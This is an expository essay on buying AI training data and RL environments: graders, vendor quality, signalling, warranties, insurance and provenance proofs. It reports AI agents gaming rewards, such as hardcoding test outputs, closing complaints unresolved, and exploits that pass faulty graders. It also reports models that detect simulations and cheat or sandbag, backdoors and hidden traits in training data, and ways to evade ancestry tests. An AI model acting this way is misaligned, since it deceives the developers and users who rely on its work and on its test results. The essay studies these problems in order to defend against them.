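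With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted code that behaved differently from the correct solution. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% did. Some of these differences may not matter to a user, but the figures were still 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on cases mentioned in the problem description. A vendor's statement that an adversarial agent found no exploits therefore means little unless the vendor names the agent.

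The attack can also raise false alarms. When Rajan did not show Sonnet 5.5 the correct solution, 31% of its supposed exploits that passed the tests were the correct solution. A buyer who treated every passing attack as proof of a faulty grader would discard good tasks.

Rajan also checked 873 transcripts from the training data of an open coding model. Each had passed its tests with code that differed from the reference solution. A language model judged 6.9% to be wrong, and the estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined two models' reviews. One wrong solution removed security checks from a login service. No person labelled the cases, and the transcripts came from only 12 software projects, so the rate may not apply to other collections.

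Graders can also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this fault in at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks. Training on such a task penalises the model for a correct solution, and the task's low pass rate makes it look difficult rather than broken.

Vendors may do better than these figures suggest. Reflection describes the tasks it bought as high-quality and difficult, while the open collections needed extensive filtering. But it does not report what share of vendors' tasks failed its checks, so the two can't be compared directly.

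Even careful checks before training miss some faults. *Avalon-M1* reports auditing its environments in advance, then making 305 fixes across 114 sets of environment code during a single training run. As the agents improved, they found weaknesses that the audits had missed. Some faults will therefore appear only after the buyer has paid, and a task that was safe for one model may be exploitable by a stronger one.

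### What vendors get wrong

A buyer's view of common mistakes comes from Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, which the newsletter Latent Space published in June 2026. She has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. She complains that vendors sell broken software as training environments, and traces several faults to the behaviour they teach:

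- **Old data.** A simulated sales database returns out-of-date records when it is busy. The agent makes a sensible decision based on those records, gets a penalty, and learns to avoid the correct procedure.
- **Tests that a model can satisfy without solving the problem.** A coding agent copies the expected outputs into its program and gets full marks, but the program fails on the first real input.
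- **Rewards for appearances.** A customer support agent earns a reward for marking a complaint as resolved. It learns to close complaints without fixing the customer's problem.

The support agent could later look efficient in a company's statistics while failing to help its customers. The buyer could have found this fault by reading transcripts, but not by checking whether the pass rate was in the right range.

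Auriel W advises teams to fix the environment before blaming the model if more than 5% of attempts fail because of environment faults. In a separate essay, *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly*, she writes that models notice signs of a simulation, such as nonsense email addresses. The models may then cheat, exploit the scoring criteria or make little effort, and training can reinforce those habits.

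Her advice draws on years of reading transcripts, but she gives no counts, and her examples are illustrations rather than documented incidents. A buyer can use the examples to decide what to look for, but not to learn which faults are most common or how vendors compare.

### Published standards

A shared acceptance standard would let buyers compare vendors and save vendors from meeting different demands for each customer. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) announces plans for part of such a standard. OpenEnv is an open project that standardises how developers package and run environments. Its committee includes buyers such as Reflection and vendors such as Mercor and Fleet AI.

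OpenEnv plans an automatic validation tool to "measure environment quality and contribution to model learning". The June announcement lists the tool as future work and gives no passing score. An environment with a harmful side effect could still score well. OpenEnv also leaves reward design to other software, although buyers worry most about faulty rewards.

*Good Benchmarks* (2026) offers more specific rules for task designers. A task should behave the same way every time and give the agent all the information it needs. Designers should check whether an agent can get the reward without doing the task and, if so, find and fix the weakness that allows it. They should then rerun the normal solution, because the fix may have made the task impossible. A buyer could write these rules into a contract, but would still have to agree with the vendor on how thoroughly to search for such weaknesses.

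### Model output sold as human work

Vendors often hire contractors to write tasks, answers and scoring criteria. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it was hard to make sure contractors were "not just using LLMs" (large language models). Huxiu similarly mentions reports of experts lending their names to synthetic data.

There is a second information asymmetry between the contractor and the vendor. A vendor may honestly describe a dataset as human-written when some contractors used a model to write it. The buyer then cannot learn which model they used, which may determine whether the data can pass on a hidden trait.

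Evidence on how often online workers submit answers written by language models is indirect. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from these workers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers, 44 reported seeing some that a language model had generated. That 44% is a share of researchers, not of answers. More studies could be affected, since some researchers may not have looked or may have missed well-disguised cases.

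Those 44 researchers most often relied on the style of the text. About 64% noticed AI-like writing, 43% overly fluent or generic answers, and 32% close similarities between workers' answers. These signs are unreliable because a worker can tell a model to write differently, and some people naturally write like a model. A buyer who rejects every suspicious answer will lose some genuine work and may refuse to pay honest contractors.

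Researchers who expected model-written answers still received them. Of the 44 researchers, 41 had anticipated the problem and 31 had taken precautions. These figures cover academic studies, not AI developers' suppliers. The suppliers' contractors may be better paid and more closely supervised, but they may also have more practice with language models.

A vendor could monitor contractors as they work instead of judging only the finished text. A lawsuit alleges that Mercor monitors contractors' computers and shares the data with clients, according to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The report does not say that Mercor does this to detect the use of language models. Monitoring could provide better evidence of such use than writing style does, but it intrudes on contractors' privacy and can miss a model running on a second device.

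### Buying a company that holds synthetic data

A company that buys an AI business can ask for records that an ordinary customer would rarely see. Mayer Brown advises such buyers to obtain a full inventory of the business's datasets, separated into synthetic, licensed and scraped material. For synthetic data, it advises them to ask which model generated it, what that model was trained on, and whether the business has verified that the data improves performance.

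The firm asks which model generated the data, mainly for legal reasons. Many providers forbid customers from using a model's output to train competing models, and a breach could make the dataset unusable for its intended purpose. The answer would also help a buyer assess the risk of subliminal learning. But a supplier that broke the provider's terms has a reason to hide which model it used.

Mayer Brown also recommends checking whether the target acquired the source material lawfully and whether synthetic records could reveal personal data. Between signing and closing, the target should not relax its quality checks and should report any dispute over where the data came from.

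The firm lists infringement claims, weak ownership rights and regulatory penalties as losses for the two sides to divide. The list omits the cost of retraining a model that develops an unwanted behaviour, so a buyer worried about hidden traits would have to raise that cost in the negotiations.

### Why buyers make their own

One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing", meaning that developers were building more environments themselves. According to Barber and Denain, developers do this to avoid paying vendors' profit margins, keep their training priorities confidential, and use their own expertise in fields such as AI research.

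Producing data in-house can also make hidden quality less of a problem. A developer that makes its own data can record which model wrote it, choose the checks and change the process when a fault appears. Its data team has less reason than an outside seller to conceal a bad result. But Barber and Denain do not list unverifiable quality among the reasons for the shift to in-house production, and Reflection's complaint about vendors' tasks was their price, so it is unclear how much of the shift is a response to a lemons problem.

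Buyers have moved in different directions. According to Huxiu, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI rarely buys data for its Kimi models, while ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba bought more data from outside suppliers in 2026. A developer that needs experts in dozens of professions may find it cheaper to pay a vendor that already has them.

A developer that makes its own data still has to check it. Reflection used an AI agent to write office tasks and a judge from the same model family to approve them. It then had a different model family review the approved tasks, and kept about 42% of them. A customer who relied on the first judge's approval would have received all the rejected tasks, though some of them may have been sound.

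## Which promises can a good seller make that a bad one cannot copy?

A buyer who can't test for a hidden trait may still learn something from what the seller is willing to promise. A supplier of clean data wants to show that its data is clean so it can escape the pooling price, but a supplier of tainted data gains from sending the same message. Signalling, a costly step by the informed side, separates the two only if the supplier of tainted data would not find the step worth copying.

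### What makes a signal credible

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) works out the condition for employers who can't see how productive an applicant is. In its example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the first group y and the second group y/2, and education does not make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches level y* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers choose not to reach y* if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive workers choose to reach it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, so the employer can then tell the groups apart by education alone.

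If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Much of what a data supplier might advertise is uninformative for the same reason. A statement that a dataset has passed internal review is as easy to write when it is false as when it is true. A high benchmark score is also uninformative about a hidden trait that doesn't affect the score.

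Even a signal that works can be wasteful. Suppose y*, the level of education that earns the higher wage, is 1.5 and a fifth of the workers are less productive. The productive workers keep 1.25 after paying for their education and the others get 1, but without signalling everyone would get the average of 1.8. A promise to pay compensation is less wasteful because the money goes to the buyer instead of being used up.

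### Why silence should count against a seller

Sellers who can prove what they say may not need a costly signal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent but can't lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a silent seller has an empty box. Every seller with any apples therefore discloses how many, even a monopolist. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) likewise found that buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

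This unravelling of silence would solve much of the problem for training data, but it requires claims that buyers can check. If a developer treats a refusal to name the teacher model that generated a dataset as a bad sign, a seller can falsely name a respectable one. Grossman also warns that the result fails when disclosure is costly. A supplier with good data may refuse to answer because it treats its methods as a trade secret.

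Buyers also learn less from silence when some sellers don't know whether their data is tainted, so unravelling works better once testing is common. Suppose 20 of 100 datasets are tainted, and a quarter of the suppliers have run a reliable test and can prove the result. Twenty of those 25 have clean data, so they disclose the result and sell at 100. The other five stay silent, along with the 75 that never tested. A quarter of these 80 datasets are tainted, so a developer will pay up to 62.5 for one, and the five suppliers who know their data is bad can sell at that price. If half the suppliers had tested, a third of the silent ones would have tainted data and the price would fall to 50. An untested supplier with costs of 60 would then have to test or leave the market.

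Grossman raises another difficulty, which applies particularly well to hidden traits. A house can have so many possible defects that the buyer doesn't know what to ask about. Laws that require sellers to disclose every material defect they know of are meant to address this, but sellers may then disclose so much that buyers can't pick out what matters.

### A warranty on a dataset

When quality is hard to verify, Grossman suggests a warranty against something that is easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. Suppose a developer pays 100 for a dataset, and the supplier promises to pay W if a harmful trait surfaces in the trained model and the developer traces it to the data. This happens with probability 0.5 for a tainted dataset. For a clean one the probability is 0.02, because the developer will occasionally blame the wrong supplier. With the same production costs as before, the average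 profits are

tainted supplier: 100 − 10 − 0.5W = 90 − 0.5W,

clean supplier: 100 − 60 − 0.02W = 40 − 0.02W.

Once W exceeds 180, tainted suppliers lose money on average and stay away. Clean suppliers pay about 3.6 for the promise and keep 36.4. This meets Spence's condition because the same promise costs a tainted supplier 25 times as much.

The payout has to exceed the developer's loss to keep a tainted supplier from making the same promise. A tainted dataset is worth 150 less than a clean one, but a payout of 150 would still leave the tainted supplier with an average profit of 15, because half of its bad deliveries never lead to a claim. The less often developers trace a trait to its source, the larger the payout has to be.

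| Chance of tracing a tainted dataset | Payout needed to deter tainted suppliers | Clean supplier's profit at that payout |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180 | 36.4 |
| 20% | 450 | 31.0 |
| 5% | 1,800 | 4.0 |
| 4% | 2,250 | −5.0 |

At a 5% chance of tracing, clean suppliers make almost no profit, and below 4.5% no warranty can both deter tainted suppliers and leave clean ones a profit. Clean suppliers would keep much more if developers made fewer mistaken claims: with only 0.5% of clean datasets wrongly blamed, a clean supplier offering a warranty of 1,800 would keep 31.

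A payout of 1,800 is also 12 times the developer's loss, so a developer could profit by blaming an innocent supplier. Courts in common-law countries may refuse to enforce an agreed sum so far above the likely damage. Many suppliers also could not pay it. A supplier with assets of 300 can lose no more than 300, however much it promises. A 5% chance of being traced therefore costs it at most 15 on average, and selling tainted data is still profitable. A clean start-up with the same assets can't make a more convincing promise. If the supplier has sold the dataset to 20 developers, all of them may claim at once. Anonymous sellers, like most operators of unofficial API resale services, risk even less.

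The contract must also define the event that triggers payment. It could adapt Ye and colleagues' test for side effects, using an agreed model so that a third party could repeat the test. But the warranty would then cover only behaviours that someone had anticipated and named.

When neither side knows about the trait, a warranty gives the seller more reason to test by making it bear the loss, but it can't separate good sellers from bad ones.

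### Letting suppliers choose their terms

The developer can also propose the terms. The economists Kurlat and Scheuer note that this is usually called signalling when the informed side proposes the contract and screening when the uninformed side does. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 how an insurer can screen customers with a menu of policies. Customers who expect few accidents choose a cheap policy with limited cover, while riskier ones pay more for full cover.

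A developer could get dataset suppliers to reveal what they are selling by letting them choose between a high price with a warranty and a low price without one. Suppose the bad datasets are merely weak, worth 20 to the developer and costing 10 to make, and that keeping money available for claims costs any supplier 12% of the warranty amount. The developer offers either 100 with a warranty of 130, or 20 with no warranty. A weak supplier earns 10 from the low price and 9.4 from the high one, so it takes the low price. A clean supplier earns 21.8 from the high price and would lose 40 at the low one, so it takes the high price.

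Competition between developers can make this menu unstable. If only 10% of datasets are weak, the average one is worth 92. A rival developer can offer everyone 85 with no warranty, which both kinds of supplier prefer to the menu, and make 7 per dataset. But another developer can then offer 90 with a small warranty of 20. Only clean suppliers switch, because they would earn 27.2 instead of 25, while weak ones would earn 67.6 instead of 75. The rival then pays 85 for data worth 20. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that in cases like this no set of contracts is stable, because someone can always profit by offering a different one. Later theorists found stable outcomes by assuming that firms anticipate how their competitors will react.

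If bad data is harmful, as in the main example, the developer has no use for the second item on the menu, so it would offer only the contract with the warranty.

### Refunds, deposits and reputation

A refund is the simplest promise, but it costs the seller at most the price. A supplier of tainted data that promises to refund the full price of 100 still makes an average profit of 40 when developers trace half of tainted datasets. A refund alone would deter the supplier only if developers traced more than 90% of them.

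Holding back payment has the same effect on the supplier's profit. If the developer pays the 100 only after a trial period in which no trait appears, the tainted supplier again expects to make 40. The developer also doesn't have to recover money from a company that may have closed. But the clean supplier must finance its costs of 60 during the trial and trust the developer not to invent a defect.

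With a performance bond, the supplier deposits money with a third party or pays a surety company to guarantee the sum. The stake can then exceed the price without the developer having to rely on the supplier's finances. But if posting the bond costs 12% of its value, a clean supplier that posts 180 keeps 14.8 instead of 36.4. At that cost, a bond can deter tainted suppliers and still leave clean ones a profit only if developers trace at least a fifth of tainted datasets.

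Reputation works like a bond that a seller builds up over time. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explained honest dealing by the profits a seller would lose if its customers left. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises the condition as expected future prices exceeding the cost of making one more unit, and adds that the theory had not settled what happens to those profits when new sellers can enter freely. For the supplier that sells a dataset every quarter, a 5% chance of being traced is well below the 14% needed to deter cheating. Spence's job applicants are in the market too rarely to invest in reputations, so his theory relies on the cost of the signal.

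### When an insurer does the screening

Insurance lets a seller with few assets promise a large payout, but it can also destroy the signal. Suppose 40% of datasets are tainted and an insurer covers the warranty of 180 for every supplier at the same premium. The premium equals the average claim of 38.2, more than ten times a clean supplier's expected claims, and leaves the clean supplier only 1.8 per sale. A tainted supplier keeps 51.8 because the insurer pays for its bad data.

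The insurer therefore has to tell clean suppliers from tainted ones. If it uses the earlier test, which catches 80% of tainted datasets and wrongly rejects 5% of clean ones, the premium falls to about 14. Allowing for rejected datasets, clean suppliers make 21.5 per dataset and tainted ones still make about 7. If suppliers also had to pay half of each claim, tainted ones would make a small loss and clean ones would make about 26. In this example, the insurer has to both test datasets and make suppliers share the loss for tainted datasets to be unprofitable.

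Grossman was surprised that sellers don't offer warranties more often, and noted that people buy health insurance from insurers rather than doctors. He thought it important that the seller provide the cover, so that its terms vary with the seller's quality. An insurer's cover could do the same if the insurer knew each seller's quality and priced accordingly, but he thought this was rare.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI insurers should run realistic tests and deliberate attacks on each system, use the results to set premiums, and charge less to companies that give testers deeper access. They point out that an ordinary auditor loses little when it approves a bad system, while an insurer has to pay. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells this kind of cover.

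Results from the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, cited as evidence that good selection pays, are weaker evidence than they look. The gap between the best and worst quarter of groups in the share of premiums lost to claims grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. But ranking insurers by their results guarantees a gap, and luck alone would widen it in a bad year.

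### The AI guarantees and policies on offer

Model sellers make some promises directly. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud include indemnities that help with claims about intellectual property and outputs. They describe these indemnities as narrow, because a model provider won't accept unlimited liability for everything its customers build. A smaller seller may have no insurance behind its own promises. Armilla, which sells AI insurance, advises technology firms to ask whether their existing policies exclude the indemnities and guarantees they give customers.

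Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, is probably the closest product to the warranty in the dataset example. The seller of an AI system guarantees its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. According to Leung and colleagues, the premium depends on volume and each guarantee has a limit. Armilla offers a product warranty that vendors use to stand out when selling to large companies. Such a guarantee can reveal quality if the insurer charges sellers of worse systems more. But if it pays out only when accuracy falls, the seller of a backdoored model that stays accurate can offer it as cheaply as an honest seller.

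Liability policies are broader, but they mainly protect a company against claims by its own customers. Armilla launched one in April 2025 with backing from underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance* says the policy covers underperformance, including when an AI system fails "to perform as intended". Armilla later raised the limit to $25 million per organisation (Armilla, 2026), and AIUC offers up to $50 million to companies that pass an audit against its own standard. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla also screens its customers by testing models for vulnerabilities before covering them, and that it avoids medical diagnosis and mental health applications.

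Newer policies list more causes of loss. Corgi sells optional modules for risks such as misuse of training data and attacks on models (Corgi 2026). In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. The policy's triggers include unsafe outputs, adversarial manipulation, unstable behaviour and model drift (Bacudo 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). It will be available from January 2027 and may also pay some of the customer's own costs, including correcting outputs (National Law Review, *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*).

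None of these descriptions mentions the risk that harmless-looking training data will change a model's behaviour on another subject. Nor does the list of 55 AI threats that Leung and colleagues compared with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The closest threats on the list are deliberate attacks. Eight products are publicly advertised as covering data poisoning, and Armilla, AIUC and the cyber insurer Coalition claim to cover a compromised foundation model (a general-purpose model that other companies build on). No product is advertised as covering a missing record of where a model or its data came from. These counts are generous because Leung and colleagues relied on public marketing rather than contracts.

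An insurance policy with a broad trigger, such as unsafe output, might still cover some of the harm a hidden trait causes. If a company's coding agent has a backdoor and damages a customer's system, the policy might cover the customer's claim whatever the cause. A developer that finds the backdoor before it causes harm would have no such claim to pass on to its insurer, and would probably have to pay for retraining unless its policy covered that cost.

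Other policy terms could remove even the cover for harm. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including systemic defects, because three providers supply over 80% of deployments and one defect could produce thousands of claims. A customer whose policy had that exclusion would not be covered for losses caused by a trait that came with a purchased model. Trout and colleagues admit that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's setup caused a loss. They also suggest that policies specify whether similar errors traced to "one bad dataset" count as a single loss, which matters because policies limit the payout per loss.

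Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company (aicentral, *The coverage gap*). But they can't price a failure in a widely used model that affects thousands of companies at the same time. The same newsletter quotes an exclusion proposed by the insurer W. R. Berkley for claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, found such exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies in November, and customers often hadn't checked for them.

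Some companies combine insurance with continuous supervision. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. This could limit the damage from a trait that nobody found before purchase, if the monitor recognises the harmful action. It would do less to identify the supplier responsible. Trout and colleagues say an insurer should ask about the provenance of training data, among other things, but an insurer that can't check the answer is in the same position as the buyer.

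## Can a seller prove where data or a model came from?

Whether a dataset passes on a hidden trait depends partly on which model generated it and which model trains on it, and reading the data may not reveal its source. A buyer who knows the source model can check whether its own model has the same base model, look up the source model's known faults, and find the affected data if another fault is discovered later. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) describes synthetic data as having two histories: how it was generated and how it affected a model. The effect on a model is hard to interpret without knowing how the data was generated.

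For now, buyers often have to take the seller's word for where data or a model came from, and some sellers don't say. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, the field that names a model's parent is optional and unverified. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60% of the models there have no documented parent.

### Signed records

A supplier can record which teacher model, prompts and filters it used, add hashes of the dataset and the teacher's weights, and sign the record. This uses two standard cryptographic tools. A hash is a short string computed from a file of any size, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Model signing applies the same method to a file of weights.

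The signature proves that the key holder made this statement about exactly this file, and that nobody has changed either since. Anyone can check it in moments at almost no cost, but the buyer still has to trust the signer to tell the truth. A supplier of tainted data can sign a false record as easily as a supplier of clean data can sign a true one, so the signature fails Spence's condition for a credible signal. The signature is more useful after the sale, because a supplier that gave a warranty can't deny what it said about the data.

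### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation replaces the seller's word with a statement signed by a chip. It works as follows:

1. The chip runs a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter.
2. The system records hashes of the program and of the model weights it loads.
3. The chip signs these hashes with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

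Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 processor with and without this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced total output by less than 3% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. With a single request, output fell by 15%. The results for 64 requests matter more to API providers, which serve many customers at once.

Attestation would directly address model substitution, and it could also help customers of closed models, because a developer can publish a hash of its weights without publishing the weights. A customer can't learn how the model behaves from the hash, but can use a matching hash to confirm that the model running today is the one they tested last month.

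The customer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge an attestation. The customer also has to know what the attested program does, so Cai and colleagues call for open-source software and a reliable way to distribute model hashes. All of this depends on the provider agreeing to offer attestation.

### Proofs of training data

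Attesting to a finished model does not show how its developer trained it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for a developer to prove which data produced a set of weights. The developer gives a trusted verifier its data, its code and the checkpoints it saved during training. The verifier then makes three checks:

1. **The random seed.** The developer must calculate the seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one record changes the order completely, which makes it hard to invent a second dataset that leads to the same weights.
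2. **Memory of recent data.** A model predicts text it has just trained on unusually well. For a piece of data d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen data) − (loss on d), where loss measures prediction error. On average, M should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d.
3. **Retraining.** The verifier repeats a few suspicious stretches of training and compares the results with the reported checkpoints.

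If the verifier samples 1% of the data, the first two checks use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training run. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the checks exposed records that joined two different training runs, contained invented checkpoints or listed more data than the developer had used.

Secret additions are harder to find. The memory check doesn't work on data the verifier has never seen, and retraining helps only if the verifier picks the right stretch of training to repeat. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and therefore cannot rule out a backdoor. Ye and colleagues changed a small model's behaviour with about 150 examples, which may well be too few for this method to detect. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data is not known in advance, so it can't be used to check what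 a model learned in a purchased training environment.

The developer also has to reveal its data, weights and code to the verifier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests giving the verifier only hashes and running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The seller publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them, and then proves statements about calculations made with those weights. The buyer relies on cryptography and doesn't need to trust the seller, a chip manufacturer or a verifier with access to secrets.

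Proving a whole training run this way is still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system, Kaizen, that takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi's GPT-2 run would take about half a year, even if GPT-2 were as small as the image model.

Proving that a model produced a particular output takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. Proving every answer this way would be too slow, but a customer could demand proofs for a few chosen at random. The paper's own protocol commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds and takes 12 milliseconds to check, but its proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes,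 and discloses some of the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) instead proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can work on the proof at once.

Liang and colleagues present a method for a seller to prove that a model achieved a given score on a test. The auditor chooses the scoring rule, the seller commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test texts, so the seller cannot tailor the model to them. The seller runs the model on the texts and proves the score. For a text of 512 tokens, they estimate that a proof takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it takes less than half a second. They calculated these times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations and did not time a complete proof.

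Proofs for 3,000 such tests, at 131 seconds each, would take about four and a half days on one graphics processor. The seller could then use the same commitment to prove that later answers came from the tested model. But the proof would still be valid if the model detected the test and behaved better than usual. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance.

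### Testing for shared ancestry

A buyer can look for evidence of a model's origin without the seller's help. Ancestry tests check whether one model's weights derive from another's, for example through fine-tuning.

One such test uses the order of a neural network's hidden units, the elements between input and output. This order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the output. Models with independent starting weights therefore have unrelated orders, while a fine-tuned model largely keeps its parent's order. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the matched units are in the same positions, the models almost certainly share starting weights. That is the condition in Cloud's theorem on subliminal learning, so the test suits a buyer who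 has the weights of both its own model and the teacher.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads only 100–300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and compares this sample with 37 known base models. If someone has merged several models into one, the tool can also estimate the proportion of each.

Other tests need only answers from the suspect model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether two models choose the same next token after random prompts more often than unrelated models do. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to which the possible parent confidently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely choose.

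| Test | Access to the suspect model | Related models detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | All weights | 69 of 69 pairs | Rate set by the tester |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 comparisons |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text answers | 87.8% | 1% |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Text answers | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches |

False alarms add up when a buyer checks many possible parents. At a rate of 1% per comparison, comparing one unrelated model with 37 candidates would produce 0.37 false matches on average. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that instead returns a list with a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing every true parent among the candidates. A cautious buyer can treat every model on the list as a possible parent.

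A seller might also falsely claim that a model was derived from a reputable one. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests such claims and reports an AUROC of 0.977 for the Llama 3 family.

These error rates mostly apply to sellers who are not trying to evade the test. A seller can defeat Zhu's main test by shuffling the model's hidden units, although a second version resists this by realigning them first. Nikolić's and Zhang's tests assume that the seller hasn't adapted the model to avoid detection.

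Even a close match may not settle a dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.3–0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

### Identifying the teacher

Ancestry tests that compare weights miss distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher), because the student's weights don't come from the teacher. A buyer who has the training text can try to identify the teacher from its style. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier on passages about financial risk written by seven models. It identified the right model for 98.7% of the original passages and 96.7% after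 translation into another language and back. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after rewriting in a different style, compared with 14% for guessing.

Even when the classifier was allowed to abstain, it confidently misidentified 41% of passages after the style rewriting. Long conversations can also mislead a classifier. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a model that continues a conversation started by another model picks up the first model's style. When a DeepSeek model took over from Claude Sonnet, the detection score fell from 0.97 to 0.72.

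A buyer of a finished model has no training text to examine, but can test whose writing the model has learned to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a student model S with an earlier version R. For each possible teacher, they calculate

score = (R's average surprisal) − (S's average surprisal)

on text the teacher wrote. The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify it.

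They also tested whether the method could detect when the true teacher was not among the candidates. It detected 13 of 19 distilled students. With the true teacher removed, it produced no false positives if the researchers had calibrated it on other students of the same teachers, but it produced five in 19 if the teacher was new. It also failed completely when the researchers hid the teacher's reasoning and used only its final answers. Developers hide the reasoning of many closed models.

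*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies a student model's teacher using only text from the student and the possible teachers. Building on *Who Taught You That?* (2025), it compares sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb and an adverb. The method detected the teachers of 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation, with no false accusations in either group. With only 19 students per group, the true false-accusation rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. The method also correctly traced 12 public models to DeepSeek-R1 after other developers had trained them further.

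Jang and colleagues warn that closely related teachers are hard to tell apart and that later training can erase the evidence, so a negative result does not prove that a developer never used a teacher's outputs. Both methods also choose from a list of candidates. If the real teacher was a private copy of a listed model with a secret instruction to love owls, the buyer would probably get the name of the public model and not learn about the instruction.

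The teacher's developer can also watermark the model's outputs in advance. *Watermark Basins* (2026) detects students of a watermarked teacher, with false-alarm rates that match the level the tester chooses. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, used no watermark and detected every distilled model in their test at a 2% significance level, but they tried only one teacher and one base model for the students.

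### What a proven origin rules out

A supplier could use an attested program to prove that a dataset came from a named, unmodified open-weight model under a stated prompt. The program checks the hash of the weights, applies the prompt, and signs a hash of the model's output. The buyer then compares the hashes with those of the published weights and the delivered file.

| Possible source of a hidden trait | Does the proof rule it out? |
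|---|---|
| Secret instructions to the teacher | Yes, if the buyer can read everything the teacher was given |
| Secret fine-tuning, or a backdoor added to the teacher's weights | Yes |
| A different model in place of the named one | Yes |
| Changes to the data after generation | Yes |
| Biased selection of the outputs | Only if the proof also covers the selection |
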